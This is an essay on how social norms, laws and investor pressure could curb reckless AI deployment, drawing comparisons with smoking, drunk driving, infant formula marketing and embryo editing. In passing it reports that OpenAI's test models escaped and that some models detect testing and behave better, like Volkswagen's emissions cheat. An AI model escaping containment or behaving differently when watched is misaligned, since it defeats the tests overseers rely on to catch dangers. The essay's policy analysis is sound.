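The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, pressures developers more systematically through its AI Safety Index, in which outside reviewers grade them. The index is meant to make careless companies look worse than their competitors. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

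The index has persuaded some companies to answer questions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that companies showed little or no interest at first, but five of the nine completed the latest survey. He also said that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies, a claim outsiders cannot check.

Yet the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all completed the survey, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. Reputational pressure clearly failed to hold them to these commitments, perhaps because a pause could let a competitor get months ahead, whereas answering a survey takes only some staff time.

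xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and did not complete the survey. Its rivals' criticism in 2025 may have helped to produce safety reports, but a year later it had not produced a company that the reviewers considered safe. Musk may care little about the opinion of rivals he publicly quarrels with, or of a panel that he can dismiss as activists.

The grades are an imperfect measure of conduct. The reviewers rely largely on public documents, so a company could improve its grade by describing its precautions better, and one that discloses little could get a lower grade than it deserves. Several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, which lets customers download and modify its models, complained that the index penalises this approach. The rankings can also mislead, because a company can rise when another falls. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth,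 but xAI's fall alone would have moved it up one place.

Press exposure had a smaller success at OpenAI. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that by July 2025 OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, but only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. None of the other companies in that edition had published theirs, so the exposure evidently did not convince OpenAI's competitors that they had to be equally open.

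### From voluntary promise to legal duty

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding severe risks in its most capable models and responding to any it finds. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2018), then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted how such a practice might become law. He argued that regulation would be much easier if researchers and companies first agreed on norms for AI, because their conventions could become "templates for law".

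Developers first promised to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and state laws later required it. In July 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their most powerful new models. In Seoul the next year, developers also promised to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

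Most frontier developers had already published frameworks, so the norm seems to have come first and served as a model for legislators. Even xAI had one before SB 53 passed; its report on Grok 4 refers to a "Risk Management Framework". When most companies already do what a law would require, legislators can answer the objection that compliance is impossible or ruinously expensive.

However, governments helped to create the norm. The White House obtained the first promises, and Britain and South Korea hosted the summit in Seoul. Companies that signed may have hoped to avoid legislation or to influence it. If so, their promises were partly a response to possible laws, and it is misleading to treat the norm and the law as separate causes.

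SB 53 probably affected the companies that cared least about the norm. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and declared that it complied. Its safety report came about six weeks later than is usual in the industry, but it met the legal deadline. Britain passed no such law. While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle said that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests, but after he became technology secretary, the government delayed its plans to regulate AI. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google could therefore cite only a voluntary promise.

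California's SB 53 did not preserve all of companies' voluntary promises. It lets each developer write its own framework, so a company can publish one without a commitment to pause. By July 2026 these frameworks were compulsory, but four leading companies had weakened their commitments to pause. The law may have made this easier, if managers came to see legal compliance as all that anyone could expect of them.

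Cooter's theory predicts that such a law would also change what developers expect of one another. Nobody has measured this, because nobody surveyed AI staff about their colleagues' views before and after January 2026. The prediction is plausible because an engineer who wants to delay a release can now tell her manager that the company would be breaking the law, which is easier than telling him that her friends would disapprove. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, so she might need to see fewer colleagues object before she objects herself.

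### Limits that the companies proposed themselves

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman tried to establish a norm of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but insisted that developers must continue to build smarter AI. The two main principles are that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two executives also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

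OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. This is a conditional preference of the kind Bicchieri describes, since each company would hold back if it expected the others to. But each would also need to see whether the others were keeping to the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

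Suppose a model reads a passage of *n* words and, before seeing each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 20%, the perplexity falls to 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

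Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI and adding that it had shared more than Anthropic had. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and said he was "responding in kind" (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two competitors had disclosed valuable information within weeks of each other without any legal duty to. Kaplan may have been responding to Pachocki's example, to unflattering comparisons or to both. He had also already signed the employees' statement in favour of pacing.

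Kaplan agreed with the aim and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but he thought a limit based on it would have drawbacks that developers would need to offset. The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well. A company could therefore keep making its models more capable without breaking the limit.

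Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how fast capability improves when perplexity doesn't. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If the best models normally gained 10 points a year, they would still gain about five under a perplexity limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models. If anything, those companies would put more effort into other methods once a limit stopped them from improving pretraining.

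A limit of this kind would not prevent reckless deployment either. A model well within the limit could still encourage suicidal users, or go on sale before its developer had finished the promised tests. Altman and Brockman were trying to control how powerful models become, so campaigners who want careful releases would need a separate norm.

OpenAI's models had escaped, several states were suing it, and the new Congress seemed likely to regulate AI, so it had good reason to propose rules it could accept. The proposal could also be sincere, since publishing the figures helped OpenAI's competitors. The proposal's greater weakness is that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop at a dangerous threshold, and both had weakened that promise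 by July.

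## Where AI differs from smoking and drunk driving

Altman and Brockman's proposal lacked a specific limit. Campaigners against drunk driving had an alcohol limit that police could test for, an alternative that let people keep going to parties, and hardly any organised opponents. The table compares smoking, drunk driving and reckless AI deployment on seven features that could affect a campaign's chances of success.

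| Feature | Smoking | Drunk driving | Reckless AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence of harm | Very strong | Very strong | Strong for some harms, disputed for catastrophes |
| Visibility of the act | Anyone nearby can see and smell it | Friends see the drinking but not the blood alcohol | A release is public, but a skipped test usually isn't |
| A clear line | Any cigarette | A legal blood alcohol limit | None yet, apart from specific promises |
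| Number and kind of actors | Tens of millions of individuals | Millions of individuals | A few frontier developers, and many organisations that use their models |
| Benefits forgone | The smoker's own pleasure | The driver's convenience | Income for the developer, and earlier benefits for everyone else |
| An acceptable alternative | Quitting, with or without help | A sober driver or a taxi | Possibly outside testing or staged release |
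| Competitive pressure | Little among smokers | Almost none | Strong among companies and among countries |

Cigarettes and drunk drivers kill so many people that researchers could measure the risk. Major AI releases are too rare for that. If skipping promised tests raised the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3% per release, researchers would need to follow more than 700 careful releases and as many careless ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and about 30 of those releases would end in serious accidents. Campaigners will therefore have to argue from near misses, such as the escape of OpenAI's test models, and from the reasons for testing. These arguments are less likely to persuade an engineer who doubts the danger than a measured risk would be.

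Restraint in AI also affects other people more than quitting smoking does. A smoker who quits gives up a pleasure and usually gains years of life, but a developer that delays a model may delay a new drug. This is a weaker objection to careful release than to stopping AI development, because a month of testing only postpones the benefits by a month. It becomes stronger if the tests find a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

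### An equivalent of the blood alcohol limit

A blood alcohol limit works well because someone other than the driver takes the reading, and the reading tracks the risk of a crash. Gene editing has a limit that is almost as clear, though it isn't a number. Some countries let scientists edit human embryos for research, but nearly all scientists agree that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

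The best candidate for a rule on AI is probably one that requires completed outside testing. The rule could be that no developer releases a frontier model until an independent tester has had the final version for 30 days and has publicly confirmed that the planned tests are finished. A journalist could check this on the day of release, even without being able to judge the results. But a developer could still be reckless while following the rule.

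| How a developer could game the rule | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Hire a lenient tester | A regulator assigns testers by lot |
| Change the model after the tests | A regulator compares the tested and released versions |
| Restrict the tests to harmless subjects | The tester publishes its list of tests in advance |
| Release the model despite a bad result | The tester publishes any serious problem that remains |
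| Call the release a "preview" | The rule covers any version that the public can use |

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as passing a safety test. Police can compare a breath reading with the legal limit, but someone has to judge whether a model that helped with two of ten simulated cyberattacks is too dangerous to release. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, so even an honest tester may miss a danger.

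Requiring a safety report on the day of release would be easier to check but easier to game, since a developer can publish a report with almost nothing in it.

### An equivalent of the designated driver

Staged release could let a developer keep selling, much as the designated driver let a group of friends keep drinking. The developer would first offer a new model to a small group, fix the problems those users found, and then give more people access.

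A developer might release a model to 1,000 people for a month, then to 100,000 for two months, and then to everyone. If each person has ten conversations a week and the model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, the first group will probably never see the flaw. The second group will see it about 80 times. If the developer instead started with a billion users, the model would give dangerous advice about 100,000 times in the first week.

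A developer could game staged release by making the first group enormous, as Google did when it offered an "experimental" model to hundreds of millions of people. It could also move to the next stage on a fixed date regardless of what users reported. A useful norm would therefore have to specify how many people each stage may include and which problems would stop the next stage. Even then, staged release would not protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing, and it works poorly for models that people can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

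A sober driver also protects everyone in the car, whereas a developer that releases its model in stages does nothing to make a rival's model safer and may lose customers to it. Gene therapy companies can refuse to edit embryos and still treat patients by editing cells that don't pass to their children. American regulators approved the first such treatment using Crispr, a gene-editing tool, in 2023. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), from the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, praises these treatments but condemns the use of edited embryos to make babies. The group's members benefit from drawing that distinction because a scandal over embryos could damage trust in the treatments they sell. AI developers would have a similar reason to support staged release if hospitals, banks and other large customers refused to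 buy models that had not gone through it.

### Infant formula and the limits of a code

Reckless deployment is mainly something companies do, so the infant formula campaign is in some ways a closer parallel than the anti-smoking campaign. In 1977 American activists called for a boycott of Nestlé. They said its marketing persuaded mothers in poor countries to replace breast milk with formula, which many had to mix with dirty water. Like critics of reckless AI releases, they objected to the companies' conduct but accepted that some people need the product.

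The campaign got results quickly. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, adopted an international code on marketing breast milk substitutes. According to *Mother-Baby Friendly Philippines*, the code aims to protect breastfeeding and to ensure the proper use of substitutes "when these are necessary". Nestlé agreed to follow the code, and the activists ended the boycott in 1984. They resumed it four years later because they thought the company was breaking its promise.

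Violations have continued despite forty years of international disapproval. Becker, Zambrano and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing*, found 153 relevant studies from at least 95 countries, covering 1981 to 2021. These studies don't show that the code failed, because researchers tend to look for violations where they expect to find them, and nobody knows how companies would have marketed formula without the code.

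Weak enforcement is a likely reason. *Are our babies off to a healthy start?* reports that none of 18 European countries had fully implemented the code. Fifteen said their rules allowed fines, but only Armenia and Turkey had fined a company in the previous three years. Germany had one of the two lowest scores, so a lack of wealth was evidently not the main obstacle. According to *Mother-Baby Friendly Philippines*, 80 countries worldwide had a monitoring system in 2020, but only 14 of those systems identified who was responsible for monitoring. Companies, meanwhile, were competing for a market worth $70.6 billion a year.

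Formula marketing is also much easier to observe than AI testing. For *Assessing Compliance*, Tello, Silva-Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 330 mothers and 66 health professionals in Ecuador, and visited 33 health facilities and 44 shops. Researchers have no comparable way to see whether an AI developer skipped a test. If companies can break a code for decades in public view, a code for AI developers will need inspectors with access to their records. Campaigners who win a promise from a developer should therefore ask who will check it and what will happen if the developer breaks it.

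### Investors who shun an industry

Miller expects investors who avoid tobacco and weapons to avoid AI too. When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price falls until others are willing to buy them. The buyers pay less for the same expected profits, so they earn a higher return. The company then gives up more of its future profits for each dollar it raises by selling new shares, so some of its projects may no longer be worthwhile.

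Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, looked for this effect in companies that sell alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Institutions such as banks and pension funds held about 23% of the shares in these companies, compared with 28% in similar ones. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks other than tobacco returned about 2.5% a year more than comparable shares. Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, repeated the analysis with newer data and contrasted the result with other stock market patterns, which tend to weaken after they are published.

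The direct effect of shunning appears to be far smaller. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates that it raises a company's cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Prices of shunned and other shares also move closely together, so other investors need little inducement to swap one for the other. Socially conscious investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market for shunning to have a significant effect. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk adds that using a trade group's higher count of such investors raises the estimate to only 8 basis points.

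If a developer sold $10 billion of shares to build a data centre, an extra 0.44 basis points would cost it $440,000 a year, 8 basis points would cost $8 million, and 2.5% would cost $250 million. But the higher returns on sin stocks don't prove that shunning costs companies this much. Gambling companies may have been lucky, and part of the return may compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits. Hong and Kacperczyk think disapproval increases that risk, so stigma could cost a developer more through the courts than through the stock market.

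Lenders may have more influence than shareholders. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024) examined what happened when banks stopped financing coal. Coal companies struggled to replace the loans because they need large amounts of money and usually borrow it from banks that know them well. Their power plants became more likely to close, and the study estimates that the banks' policies reduced emissions from energy production by the equivalent of 620 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

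Data centres also require huge investments, so an AI developer that relied on a few banks could be vulnerable in the same way. But lenders had reason to doubt coal's future, whereas many expect AI to grow. A bank that refused to finance a data centre might lose the business to another bank. It could have more effect by making outside testing a condition of the loan, since the developer might prefer a month of tests to looking for another lender.

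Shareholders could also use their votes. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that investors who sell their shares out of concern usually sell them to people who care less. A pension fund that sold its shares in a developer would lose its vote on whether the company should hire outside testers.

### Could a small profession change faster?

Campaigners against reckless AI deployment need to change a few companies and a small profession, whereas tobacco campaigners had to reach tens of millions of smokers. Researchers at rival AI companies often know one another and read the same papers, so they could all hear about a new standard within days. Their norms might therefore change much faster than the public's norms about smoking did.

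Doctors are an encouraging example. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) reviewed 57 studies and found that about 40% of American doctors smoked in the 1960s but less than 10% did by the 1980s. Smoking among all American adults had only about halved by the time of the review. In 1962, two years before the government's landmark report on the dangers of smoking, a medical journal reported a substantial decline among doctors. The surveys defined smoking differently, and some counted pipes and cigars, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among Australian physicians* (Smith and Leggat, 2008) found that Australian doctors also cut their smoking by more than the public did.

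Doctors quit smoking sooner than the public, but it still took decades. In Britain, the proportion of doctors who smoked fell from 62% in 1951 to 18% in 1990. Addiction slowed them down, and engineers who skip tests don't face that obstacle. But doctors who quit protected their own health and didn't lose patients to colleagues who still smoked, whereas an engineer who delays a release to test it may help a competitor and see no personal benefit.

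Each exception also matters more when there are few companies. Ten developers that each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year would together create a risk of about 18%. If nine of them cut their chance to 0.2%, the total would fall below 4% even if the tenth changed nothing. But the tenth could be the most dangerous. If it had a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the others had 0.5% each, the total would be about 14%, and it would still be 10% if the other nine eliminated their risk entirely.

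AI models also change within months, whereas cigarettes changed little while norms against smoking developed. A developer that releases a model every three months will release 20 in five years, and even a fast-moving norm might take that long to form. A norm against one kind of model could be out of date before most engineers had heard of it. A norm that developers finish the tests they promised would last longer because it applies to every new model, but experts would have to keep updating the tests.

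Norms about using AI may have more time to develop. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the spread of products that use them, and describes a "big gap between models and products". He and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold gradually over decades, according to a summary by Aalborg University. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, doctors will have time to agree on when a human must review its decisions. Slow adoption is less reassuring about developers, because their products can spread quickly and their models can escape before release, as OpenAI's did.

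### Gene editors after He Jiankui

Gene editing is a better test than smoking of whether a small profession can restrain its own members, because a scientist who breaks the rule may hope to become famous. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A norm against this already existed. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said that such a step would be irresponsible until scientists resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that He Jiankui had written much the same only weeks before he began.

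Several scientists abroad knew of the experiment before the announcement, and some disapproved, but none made it public. Chen and colleagues suggest that speaking out could have damaged their reputations and seemed like a breach of confidence. There was also no obvious organisation to tell about misconduct in another country. An AI researcher who hears that a foreign competitor is about to release an untested model could face the same problem, since American whistleblower laws may not protect her and no foreign regulator may be willing to act.

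Chinese state media first celebrated He's work as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the story as criticism spread. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists called the experiment "a major blow to the image and development of Chinese life sciences". The experiment stopped immediately. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later banned implanting edited human embryos, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). By 2020, 70 of the 96 countries in one survey had clear policies against pregnancies from edited embryos, and none allowed them.

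The profession therefore failed to prevent the first violation but helped stop the experiment and prompt stronger laws. This would be good enough for many kinds of misconduct, but less reassuring for AI if a single release could do enormous damage.

The norm has since come under strain. In 2021 an international society of stem cell researchers moved this use of gene editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that three startups were considering editing embryos for pregnancies in 2025. One has closed, but its co-founder has started another company. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Sam Altman's family office has backed a third startup, Preventive, according to KQED.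 Altman is thus associated with efforts to test the limits in both AI and gene editing.

Professional bodies responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, and for denying funding, equipment and materials to anyone who broke it. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call for a moratorium that November, in response to what it described as commercial efforts to normalise the practice. The Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses several gene-editing tools, already forbids its licensees to use them for changes that children would inherit. Companies that sell computing power could similarly require customers to have a model tested by outsiders before releasing it.

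The Center for Genetics and Society relays a journalist's report that several scientists privately favour a more liberal approach to embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so in public. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore support a cautious norm as well as a reckless one. If most AI engineers privately saw nothing wrong with skipping tests but each thought the others objected, publishing an anonymous poll of their views would make careless releases more likely.

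Gene editors also gave up relatively little by holding back. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could involve parents who would otherwise pass a serious genetic disease to every embryo. Other couples can usually screen their embryos instead. AI developers have far more to gain from moving first, so the restraint most gene editors showed for years is weak evidence that AI developers would hold back. Laws also helped. Every year for about a decade, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos, so nobody knows how well professional disapproval would have worked alone.

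### Across borders

Experts in different countries can know the same facts and follow different norms. Only 8% of doctors in Rhode Island smoked in 1983, compared with 42% in Japan that year and 55% in the Netherlands two years earlier, according to Smith. *An international review of tobacco smoking in the medical profession* (Smith and Leggat, 2007) covered 81 studies and found that doctors in some countries still smoked at high rates long after doctors elsewhere had quit. More recently, 28.6% of doctors at the main hospital in Cyprus smoked, compared with 26.5% of the general population, according to *Smoking prevalence and associated risk factors among healthcare professionals*. All these doctors could read the research on lung cancer, but their colleagues and patients were more used to smoking in some countries than in others.

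AI engineers in Beijing and San Francisco can read the same papers without caring equally about one another's approval. The Chinese scientists who condemned He Jiankui were worried about their country's standing abroad, so a reference group can cross borders. But He Jiankui had earlier boasted on state television that his gene-sequencing machine had shocked the world. A developer that wins praise at home for overtaking foreign rivals may even welcome their criticism.

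Companies can also move to places with weaker rules. Undark reports that the gene-editing startup Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and that another startup's co-founder suggested testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. An AI developer could move its headquarters, but it would still want customers in large markets, so governments could require outside tests before any company, domestic or foreign, sells a frontier model in their country. Such a rule would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model away for anyone to download.
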